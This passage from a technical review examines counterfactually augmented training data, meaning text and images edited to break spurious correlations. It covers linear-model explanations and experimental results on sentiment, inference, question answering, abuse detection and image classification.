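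Researchers can check whether the edits worked on individual words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, compare the share p̂ of a word's n occurrences that carry a given label with the share p₀ expected if the word revealed nothing:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ · (1 − p₀) / n)

If two labels are equally common, a word that occurs 400 times, 60% of them in positive texts, has a z-score of 4, and an imbalance that large is very unlikely to be chance. Gardner and colleagues hold that in language understanding no single word should predict the label. On their view, even "amazing" should not predict the label of a film review, because a competent reader judges the word in its context. Label-flipping edits can meet this standard only for words that editors leave in place. If editors routinely swap "amazing" for "dull" and vice versa, both words may predict sentiment better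 in the combined set than in the original.

### A linear model with a hidden common cause

Counting pairs shows that the correlation disappears, but it doesn't explain why a model would rely on genre when the text also contains the sentiment. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation based on linear regression, using two accounts of how a text and its label are related.

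On one reading, the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is positive. Let x₁ be the core feature, x₂ the spurious attribute and z a hidden common cause that influences both:

x₁ = b·z + u₁
x₂ = g·z + u₂
y = a·x₁ + u_y

The u terms are independent Gaussian noise, and V_z, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of z, u₁ and u₂. A regression of y on x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight 0, because x₂ adds no information about y once x₁ is known exactly.

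Now suppose the model sees x₁ only with some extra measurement noise of variance V_ε. With enough data, the weights become

β₁ = a·D / (D + V_ε·(g²V_z + V₂))
β₂ = a·b·g·V_z·V_ε / (D + V_ε·(g²V_z + V₂))

where D = V_z·(b²V₂ + g²V₁) + V₁V₂. As V_ε grows, β₁ falls towards zero and β₂ moves away from zero towards a fixed value. The attribute has become useful because it carries information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the noise hides. Nobody observes the words of a review with noise, but Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on a limited sample represents their meaning imperfectly, with a similar effect.

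On the other reading, the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. The hidden cause z influences the opinion y and some other property of the review, such as its genre. The opinion produces x₁ and the other property produces x₂. The clinical graph has the same structure, but with categories instead of numbers. Here x₂ gets some weight even without measurement noise, because x₁ is an imperfect sign of the opinion. The table gives the weights on x₁ and x₂ when every coefficient and every other variance equals 1.

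| Noise variance on x₁ | Text causes label: x₁, x₂ | Label causes text: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0.63, 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.27, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1, after an intervention cuts the link from z | 0.50, 0 | 0.33, 0 |

The last row shows the effect of an intervention. If the text causes the label, an experimenter who sets x₁ from outside removes the influence of z on it, which sets b to zero. Since b is a factor in the formula for β₂, the weight on the attribute x₂ becomes zero however noisy x₁ is. If the label causes the text, the experimenter sets the opinion itself, and the editor must write the review that would have followed from it with everything else unchanged. This removes the influence of z on y, so the weight on x₂ is again zero.

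Editors don't set x₁ at random, so their edits only approximate an intervention, but pairing each original with its edited copy has the same effect. If an edit changes x₁ to −x₁ and y to −y and keeps x₂, the original and its copy contribute opposite amounts to the covariances of x₂ with x₁ and with y. Both covariances are therefore zero in the combined set, so regression gives x₂ no weight.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, model the edit with a label of +1 or −1 and Gaussian core and spurious features whose means depend on the label. The best edit moves the core feature by twice its mean, towards its typical value for the other label. With one core and one spurious feature, each with mean equal to the label and variance 1, regression on the original data gives each feature a weight of one third. This classifier is 92%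 accurate on the original distribution, but 50% accurate if the link between the spurious feature and the label reverses. Training on the edited pairs gives the core feature a weight of one half and the spurious feature a weight of zero, with 84% accuracy in both settings.

### What happens when random words replace the edited ones

The linear model also makes a testable prediction. If the words that editors change correspond to x₁ and the remaining words to x₂, corrupting the edited words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious cues and reduce its accuracy most in new domains. Corrupting the remaining words should lower accuracy on the original kind of text but lower it less, or even raise it, in new domains.

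Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues took about 1,700 original IMDb film reviews and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in one of the two categories with random words from the vocabulary. They trained three classifiers on the corrupted reviews: a support vector machine (SVM), which weights individual words; a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes a text in both directions; and BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They repeated each run five times and tested on intact texts, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 0% and 100% replacement.

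| Classifier | Test texts | No words replaced | All edited words replaced | All other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM | Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| SVM | Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| SVM | tweets | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 |
| BiLSTM | IMDb | 81.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| BiLSTM | Amazon | 65.4 | 44.2 | 68.4 |
| BiLSTM | Yelp | 71.2 | 46.4 | 75.4 |
| BiLSTM | tweets | 59.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
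| BERT | IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT | Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT | Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT | tweets | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |

The SVM's results fit the prediction best. Without the edited words, it lost 11 points on IMDb and 28 on Yelp, where it did little better than guessing. Without the other words, which make up most of a typical review, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but improved in all three new domains. The spurious cues were strong enough that the SVM trained without the edited words still classified 77% of ordinary IMDb reviews correctly. But it correctly classified only 17% of the revised reviews, which keep most of the other words and carry the opposite label.

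BERT's results fit less well. Replacing up to 30% of the other words raised its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp by one to three points, but replacing all of them lowered it by 14 points on both, nearly as much as on IMDb. Text made up mostly of random words may be poor training material for a model pretrained on ordinary prose.

In a second set of film reviews, people had highlighted the decisive words without editing them. On Yelp, the SVM lost 17 points without the highlighted words and 15 without the rest, which barely distinguishes the two kinds of words. Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts, lost 26 points without the highlighted words and 4 without the rest. The paper's text describes the 4-point change as a gain, but its full results show a fall from 88.6% to 84.7%.

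In natural language inference, the number of words in each category affects the comparison. The researchers kept only sentence pairs with at least ten decisive words, so many pairs had far more decisive words than other words, and replacing all the decisive words destroyed more of the text. On MultiNLI, a dataset drawn from more varied sources than the training data, BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when the decisive words were replaced and to 70.8% when the other words were. On pairs where the two counts were within 30% of each other, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 54.6% and 61.9%, respectively. The gap shrank from 17.5 points to 7.3, so a large part of it probably came from the amount of text destroyed. Replacing the other words never improved accuracy on MultiNLI in either test.

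Automatic methods for finding decisive words did not reproduce the pattern. When the researchers replaced the words that one such method ranked as most influential on a model's output, BERT scored 82.7% on Yelp. When they replaced the other words instead, it scored 53.1%. This suggests that people picked up on something the automatic method missed, though a difference in how many words each approach marks could contribute.

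The experiment is good evidence that the words people edit carry information that transfers between domains, but weaker evidence that the edits protect a classifier for the reason given in the linear model. None of these classifiers was trained on edited copies, and the experiment didn't vary the link between a particular attribute and the label, so the results don't measure worst-case risk. Even if the linear model is right, the edits may not help in a new domain, because a spurious cue can hold there too. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues give the example of a link between genre and sentiment that carries over from book reviews to audiobook reviews. They call their analysis speculative and concede a gap between the linear model and real text.

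### When the two kinds of edit lead to the same classifier

Independence between the attribute and the label is not quite enough for the minimax result, because an attribute can be uninformative on its own and still be informative in combination with the core feature. Suppose the editor replaces the core content with content typical of the new label, chosen without regard to the attribute, and the attribute affects the text in the same way as before. In the notation of the clinical graph, the combined set then has the distribution

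P_comb(y, s, c) = ½ · P(s | y) · P(c)

This is Makar and colleagues' version of the balanced distribution, but with the two labels equally common. The rest of the earlier proof applies, so the classifier with the lowest error on this distribution is the minimax classifier for settings where the labels are equally common.

If the labels are not equally common outside the training set, label-preserving and label-flipping edits can give different classifiers. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and a note contains findings that are four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. The probability of illness is then 31%, so a classifier trained on label-preserving edits would answer "healthy". In the label-flipped set, half of the notes describe ill patients, so the same findings give a probability of 80% and the answer "ill". Weighting the two labels back to their original frequencies removes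 the difference without restoring the link between the label and the attribute.

Editors may also write copies that fit the new label too well. In the 80%/95% example, suppose the core feature matches the label in every edited copy, as it might if editors always make the new sentiment plain. The attribute still matches the label exactly half the time. But when the core feature indicates a positive label, the probability of that label is 98.8% if the attribute also indicates positive and 83.9% if it indicates negative. The true probability is 80% in both cases. The best rule still predicts the label that the core feature indicates, but its confidence depends on the attribute.

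Both kinds of edit fail if a classifier can tell the copies from the originals. It might then follow the attribute on originals and do the opposite on copies. It would be right on 95% of the combined set, against 80% if it used the core feature, and on real texts it would rely entirely on the attribute. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes a related problem in photographs, where removing an object leaves a grey box. If researchers remove the spurious object from every image that has it and add it to every image that lacks it, the grey boxes become correlated with the label as the object was. The paper's method chooses the number of edits of each type so that the boxes are equally common with either label.

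Label-preserving edits require a list of spurious attributes and a copy for each value. Label-flipping edits need no such list, and with two diagnoses one copy per note would be enough. But the editor must identify and change everything that bears on the label, because the cancellation that removes genre also removes any core feature that both versions share. If a second core feature matches the label 90% of the time and the editor overlooks it, it will match the label only half the time in the combined set. Joshi and He make the same point with a linear model, in which regression cannot distinguish an unedited core feature from a spurious one. If label-preserving edits miss a spurious attribute, it only keeps the correlation it already had.

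## Did text edited by people improve accuracy in new domains?

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on edited film reviews and tested each on three new kinds of text. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Other teams tried edited sentence pairs, yes/no questions and abusive posts, and their results ranged from clear gains to none. All of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used BERT, its successor RoBERTa or simpler classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models.

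### Collecting the edits

Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 IMDb reviews, half positive and half negative, after dropping the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. They recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, accepting only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They excluded the 60 reviews for which neither revision passed and picked one approved revision at random for each of the others, which left 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

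Two editors of the same review usually changed different words. Of the positions that at least one of them changed, both changed only about a quarter, and this share fell from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest. A long review expresses its opinion in many places, so there are many ways to reverse it. Some editors swapped adjectives, while others put admiring words in sarcastic quotation marks or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

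Inference took more work per example. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs whose premises describe everyday scenes. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and in a separate task did the same with the premise, producing four edited pairs per original. Three other workers checked every pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. After discarding about 9% of the data, they had 6,664 edited training pairs from 1,666 originals.

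In the pilot studies, workers spent about five minutes revising each review and four revising each sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the study cost $10,778 in total.

### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy on the original test reviews, then on the revised versions of the same reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM | BiLSTM | BERT |
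|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited copies | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited copies | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

With training sets of equal size, training on edited copies lowered the accuracy of the SVM and BERT on ordinary reviews by less than two points. On revised reviews, it raised accuracy by 33 points for the SVM, 32 for the BiLSTM and 9 for BERT. Adding more ordinary reviews helped much less. An SVM trained on 19,000 of them classified only 61% of the revised reviews correctly.

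The revised test set can also give a lower bound on worst-case risk. On its own, it reverses the link between the label and every attribute that the editors left alone, such as genre. If the editors changed only core features, and wrote what a reviewer with the opposite opinion would have written, the revised set is one of the distributions that an intervention can produce. A classifier's worst-case risk is then at least as high as its error on either test set. Training with edited copies lowers this bound from 45.7% to 16.3% for the SVM. For BERT, it lowers the bound only from 13.9% to 11.5%, which could be chance with 488 test reviews. The true worst case may be much higher, because other interventions could do more damage than a reversal.

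A model trained on edited texts may also score misleadingly well on test texts from the same pool of editors. BERT trained on the combined data did better on revised reviews than on originals, which suggests that the revised reviews are easier or that BERT had learned the editors' habits. Similarly, in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a paper on machine-written edits, classifiers trained on the human edits did best on human-edited test texts, but those trained on the machine edits did better on most out-of-domain sets.

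### Accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp

Kaushik and colleagues tested out-of-domain accuracy on tweets, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews from six product categories, including beauty, appliances and software. Each cell gives accuracy after training on original reviews only, then after training on originals with their edited copies. Both training sets had 3,400 reviews. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that adds up evidence from single words, and ELMo supplies pretrained word representations to a small network.

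| Classifier | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| BiLSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy fell only for ELMo on Amazon reviews, by 0.7 points. Averaged over the three test sets, it rose by 12.8 points for the BiLSTM, 12.4 for Naive Bayes, 4.5 for the SVM, 4.3 for BERT and 1.7 for ELMo. *CREST* (2023) also reports gains from the human-edited IMDb reviews on all its out-of-domain sets, for a model that selects the decisive words of a text before classifying it.

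These figures are averages over ordinary text, so they are weak evidence about worst-case risk. Film words such as "script" are rare in appliance reviews, so a classifier that relied on them loses a cue there. This is less harmful than if the same words appeared with the opposite label.

The two training sets were the same size, but the one with edited reviews cost more, since each edit cost $0.65 and IMDb already held tens of thousands of labelled reviews. The out-of-domain comparison doesn't include classifiers trained on the 19,000 original reviews, so it doesn't show whether those free reviews would have helped as much as the edited ones.

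### Can a classifier tell edited reviews from originals?

A classifier that recognises the revised copies could treat them differently and keep using the spurious attribute on real texts. Kaushik and colleagues tested for this by training models to separate original from revised reviews. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, Naive Bayes 69.2% and the SVM 67.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. On sentence pairs, BERT scored 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common answer, so it could barely tell original from revised pairs.

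The earlier 80%/95% example gives a sense of whether 77.3% is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the detector is right with probability d, and its errors are independent of everything else. A rule that follows the attribute on apparent originals and reverses it on apparent copies is then right with probability

0.95 · d + 0.05 · (1 − d)

With d = 77.3%, the rule is right 74.6% of the time, so the core feature, at 80%, is still more accurate. The rule becomes more accurate once d exceeds 83.3%. But 77.3% is an average, and BERT is probably almost certain about some reviews. For those, the attribute could still be the better predictor. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest this did not happen often.

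### Sentence pairs

Many SNLI hypotheses reveal the label without the premise. A BiLSTM that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on the hypotheses of 500,000 pairs was right on 69% of test pairs, against 35% for always giving the most common label. On pairs with a revised premise, it was right on 15%. This drop follows from how the researchers built the pairs. An original and its two revised-premise versions share a hypothesis, so the classifier gives all three the same answer. That answer is wrong for both revisions if it is right for the original, and right for exactly one of them if it is wrong for the original. Since the classifier was wrong on 31% of the originals, it would be right on half that share of the revised pairs, or 15.5%.

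BERT, which read both sentences, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Trained on 8,300 original pairs, it scored 77.8% on original test pairs and 44.6% on revised premises. Trained on 8,300 pairs of which four in five were edited, it scored 73.5% and 64.6% on the same tests. Even with 500,000 original training pairs, it reached only 54.3% on revised premises. Training on edited pairs therefore improved accuracy substantially when the link between hypothesis and label changed, but lowered it by about four points on original pairs.

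Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the same edits help in a new domain. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs with edits, on five different samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals behind the edits. They ran 20 trials with varied settings for each training set and tested on the 20,000 validation pairs of MultiNLI, which is more varied than SNLI. Median accuracy with the edits was higher than with the 1,700 originals alone, but no higher than with 8,300 ordinary pairs.

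Huang and colleagues suggest that greater diversity explains the improvement over the originals. The originals contain 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, and the set with edits contains 42,500. The equally large ordinary set contains 60,200, because changing a few words in a text adds less new language than writing a new one.

They also used artificial challenge sets. On most of these, training with edits did about as well as training on equally many ordinary pairs. On the negation set, it did worse than both that and training on the 1,700 originals alone. This set adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the label. That is close to a hard intervention on one attribute, so the result is direct evidence that training with edits can increase a model's error under such an intervention.

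Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the existing link between negation words and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' word counts support this. "No" is among the ten words that editors inserted most often when they changed a hypothesis from either entailment or neutral to contradiction, and it is not on the list for any other change to a hypothesis. Joshi and He also found that these edits worsened the negation bias.

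### What an edit costs

If edits are cheaper than new examples, a fair comparison should give the edited dataset more examples for the same money. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, made this comparison for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They asked workers to flip the answer by adding or removing up to four words, and to keep trying until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones. The resulting dataset had 17,323 questions, in clusters of about four related questions each.

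Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one r units. A cluster of c questions costs 1 + (c − 1) · r, so a budget of b buys

C = b / (1 + (c − 1) · r)

clusters. The table shows what a budget of 1,500 buys when each cluster has four questions. Without edits, it buys 1,500 separate questions.

| Cost of an edit relative to a new question | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |
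| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa on such datasets and tested it on 339 questions that experts had edited and on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, which comes from a different domain. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question, the clusters gave 9% higher accuracy than separate questions on the expert edits and 4.5% higher accuracy on MultiRC. At equal cost, the clusters did about as well as separate questions on two of the three test sets. The researchers call this competitive and recommend edits where real examples are scarce. Huang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that edits bring little benefit when size and cost are equal.

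The researchers' full training sets allow a comparison at nearly equal size. RoBERTa scored 76.5% on MultiRC after training on 9,727 questions in clusters, against 70.3% after training on BoolQ's 9,427 ordinary questions. On the expert edits, the cluster-trained model scored 69.3% and the BoolQ-trained model 71.1%, a gap well within sampling error for 339 questions. On ordinary BoolQ questions, the cluster-trained model scored 78.6% against 86.1%, a much larger loss than Kaushik and colleagues saw on film reviews. Training on both sets together gave 78.8% on MultiRC, 76.4% on the expert edits and 85.5% on BoolQ, but used about twice as many examples.

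The cost of an edit is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and compared this with $0.60 for writing a new one, a price they describe as typical but had not paid themselves. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed the work for natural language inference. They had 19 professional annotators write 8,500 training examples under each of five sets of instructions, two of which provided text to edit while the others required writing from scratch. Under all five, the annotators took three to four minutes per prompt. On those figures, an edit would cost about as much as a new example and, by the calculation above, offer no advantage.

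The annotators in that study edited a sentence into a hypothesis, a slightly different task from revising a finished example to change its label. Changing labels this way may be slower, since Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to revise one sentence, while most prompts in the timing study yielded three hypotheses. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different workers.

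Bowman and colleagues also pretrained models on each of the five datasets and then fine-tuned them on eight other language tasks. The data written from scratch under the standard instructions gave the best results. Editing a copy of the premise gave worse results, even though it largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. The label-flipping edits to SNLI seem to have strengthened that link. So the instructions editors receive matter a great deal, and removing a spurious link doesn't guarantee better average performance on other tasks.

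### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found gains out of domain from training on human-edited text. They kept the training sets equal in size by replacing part of the original data with human edits, and they compared BERT with logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights single words. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Each cell gives the score for original data only, then the score for data with edits.

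| Task | Classifier | Test texts from the training source | Test texts from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sentiment | Logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

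Accuracy fell on the training source and rose on the new source every time. But even after the gain, no classifier for sexism or hate speech scored above 0.66 on the new source.

The researchers also swapped words for synonyms in the test texts, which should leave the label unchanged. They conclude that models trained on edited texts degrade no more than the others. Their figures support this for sentiment and sexism but not for hate speech, where BERT trained on edited texts fell from 0.93 to 0.85, while BERT trained on originals fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

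Training only on edits that changed a gender word worked best for detecting sexism, while a mixture of edit types worked best for detecting hate speech. About 79% of the edits to sexist posts changed a gender word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport".

An edit like this teaches a classifier that the word "females" made the post sexist, even though most posts that mention women are harmless. A follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), measured how often classifiers wrongly flag harmless posts that contain gender or identity words. BERT wrongly flagged 16% of such non-sexist posts when trained on original data and 37% when trained with edits. For hate speech, the rate rose from 36% to 43%. The rate fell in one of the eight comparisons, from 24% to 8% for BERT on HateCheck, a set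 of test cases that researchers wrote for hate speech models.

These error rates come closer to worst-case risk than an overall score does, because they separate harmful posts with identity words from harmless ones. Classifiers trained on the original data often did much worse on the harmful posts. BERT missed 64% of the sexist posts before training with edits and 33% after. Its higher error rate fell from 64% to 37%, which was its error rate on harmless posts after training with edits. The higher of the two rates fell in seven of the eight comparisons, though sometimes by only a point. Some of this improvement may only reflect classifiers flagging more posts, which moves errors from one group to the other. It also matters who bears the errors, since the wrongly flagged posts may include people's reports of abuse they have suffered.

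### Why the results differ

The edits can improve accuracy in a new domain only if the link they break matters there. Amazon reviews lack the film vocabulary that classifiers had learned from IMDb, so a model that relied on it could lose accuracy. Crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses to fit given labels, as they did for SNLI, and models can predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that uses such cues can therefore still benefit from them on MultiNLI. This may explain why the same SNLI edits added 20 points on revised premises and nothing on MultiNLI, where ignoring a cue that still works does little to raise average accuracy.

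Pretraining probably matters too. BERT lost far less accuracy than the BiLSTM on revised reviews, and Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data included much text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. That would have left BERT with less to gain from edits. In the sentiment comparison by Sen and colleagues, logistic regression gained 16 points on the new source and BERT gained two. Both teams that found little benefit when training sets were the same size, for inference and question answering, used RoBERTa. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since BERT gained twice as much as logistic regression on sexism.

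The number of edits per original also affects any comparison between edited and ordinary data of equal size. The film data have one edited copy per review, so half of the 3,400 reviews are independent texts. The inference data have four edits per original, so the 8,300 pairs describe only about 1,700 scenes, and an ordinary sample of the same size is far more varied. Joshi and He found that the advantage of edits levels off as the training set grows.

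Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons with a current model since 2025. Recent work mostly uses language models to write the edits. *SALAD* (2025), for example, prompts one to change the words relevant to the label, and the recent studies reviewed in *COFFEQA* (2026) also use machine-written edits. The closest recent test is *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which trains classifiers on edits that language models wrote in several languages and uses human edits only as test data.

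## What happens when the edits leave out something that matters?

If label-preserving edits miss a spurious attribute, its correlation with the label doesn't change. The classifier may come to rely on it more, though, because a competing cue that the edits did cover no longer predicts the label. Edits can also cover only some values of an attribute. If label-flipping edits miss a core feature, training treats that feature as spurious.

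### A spurious attribute that nobody edits

In the earlier example, the core feature matches the label 80% of the time, and the spurious attribute matches it 95% of the time. Suppose a second spurious attribute matches the label 90% of the time, and all three cues err independently. A majority vote then makes the fewest errors on the original data, since any two cues together outweigh the third. If the edits balance only the first attribute, the best rule follows the second attribute whenever it disagrees with the core feature.

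The table gives the error rate of the best rule after each kind of training. "Reversed" means the attribute always points to the wrong label.

| Training data | Links as in training | First reversed | Second reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.3% | 28% | 24% | 100% |
| First attribute edited | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Both attributes edited | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

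If only the first attribute's link can change, editing that attribute lowers the worst-case risk from 28% to 10%, the lowest possible value, as the proof guarantees. But the proof treats everything else in the text, including the second attribute, as stable content. If the second link can also change, the guarantee doesn't apply, and a reversal that led to a risk of 24% before the edits leads to a risk of 100% after them.

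Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a general rule for when this happens. Write each cue's strength as the logarithm of its odds of matching the label, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the core feature, 2.94 for the first attribute and 2.20 for the second. Logistic regression on enough data adds the strengths of the cues that point to a label and subtracts the strengths of those that point away from it. Perfect edits set an attribute's strength to zero. The classifier therefore follows the core feature in every case only if

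strength of the core feature > sum of the strengths of all unedited attributes

The edits don't have to cover every spurious attribute. If the only unedited one matched the label 70% of the time, its strength would be 0.85, which is too low to override the core feature. Two such attributes would have a combined strength of 1.69 and would override the core feature whenever both disagreed with it.

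Alavi also proves that editing more attributes never lowers accuracy on the worst group but can lower it on other groups. The table shows both effects, since the error stays at 100% with both links reversed and rises with the second link reversed. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory and draft the proofs, but the rule for logistic regression follows directly from Bayes' rule.

### Cars, birds and watermarks

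Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a street or country scene, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The dataset has 8,000 training images and 500 test images, according to the paper's supplement, and all combinations of car type, background and object are equally common in the test set.

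The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with many methods, some of which received labels for only one of the two attributes. SUBG, for example, discards training images until the groups defined by the labels it receives are equally large. This gives the same kind of balance as perfect edits to one attribute. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the first column weighted to match the training data.

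| Method | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| CF+F, counterfactual augmentation | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 77.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Balancing the object almost eliminated errors on images where only the object misleads, but accuracy fell by about 49 points where only the background misleads. Accuracy barely changed where both mislead, so a benchmark that reported only the worst group would have shown a slight improvement. Balancing the background instead lowered accuracy where only the object misleads, though it also doubled accuracy where both mislead.

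SUBG with labels for both attributes reached only 71.1% on the training mix. Just 0.25% of the training images, about ten per type of car, have both an unusual background and an unusual object, so equalising all eight groups leaves about 80 images. Edits can balance several attributes without discarding data, which matters more with each attribute added.

The counterfactual method, CF+F, improved accuracy by 49 points on images where both attributes mislead. Li and colleagues still count it among the methods that amplify a shortcut, because the accuracy gap between the training mix and images with a misleading background grew from 15.3 to 16.0 points. There are only about 125 test images with a misleading background, so the change amounts to one or two images.

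Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did better in every column that involves a misleading background. It trains a separate final layer on each type of edited image, plus a classifier that estimates which type of shift a new image shows, and uses that estimate to weight the final layers. The edits swap backgrounds and objects between the two types of car, so whoever designs them must already know that both attributes matter.

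Several other methods try to infer the attribute from the mistakes of a briefly trained model, which may reveal only one attribute at a time. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, the model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images, but after two passes they matched the background and the object about equally often. When one of these methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), used the one-pass model, the gap for misleading backgrounds fell from 15.3 to 8.1 points, but the gap for misleading objects rose from 11.2 to 13.3. When it used the two-pass model, the background gap rose to 23.3 points and the object gap fell to 5.3.

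Attributes in natural data can also be hard to guess. Li and colleagues found that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, have Chinese text across the middle naming a carton factory or a contact person. When they added similar text to every image in ImageNet's validation set, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Someone listing attributes to edit in advance probably wouldn't have thought to include this text.

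Training on images with altered textures or backgrounds seemed to strengthen the watermark's effect on cartons. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 after either kind of altered training. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Over all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by about the same amount each time, 25.4 points after ordinary training and 25.9 and 25.0 after the two kinds of altered training. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

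Alavi tested the same effect with exact edits. In one experiment, photographs of water birds and land birds had matching backgrounds 95% of the time and matching watermarks 90% of the time, the same rates as in the example above. Editing only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark didn't match the bird. Editing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background didn't match. Accuracy on the worst group still rose, from 66.5% without edits to 85.8% with watermark edits, 93.4% with background edits and 98.2% with both.

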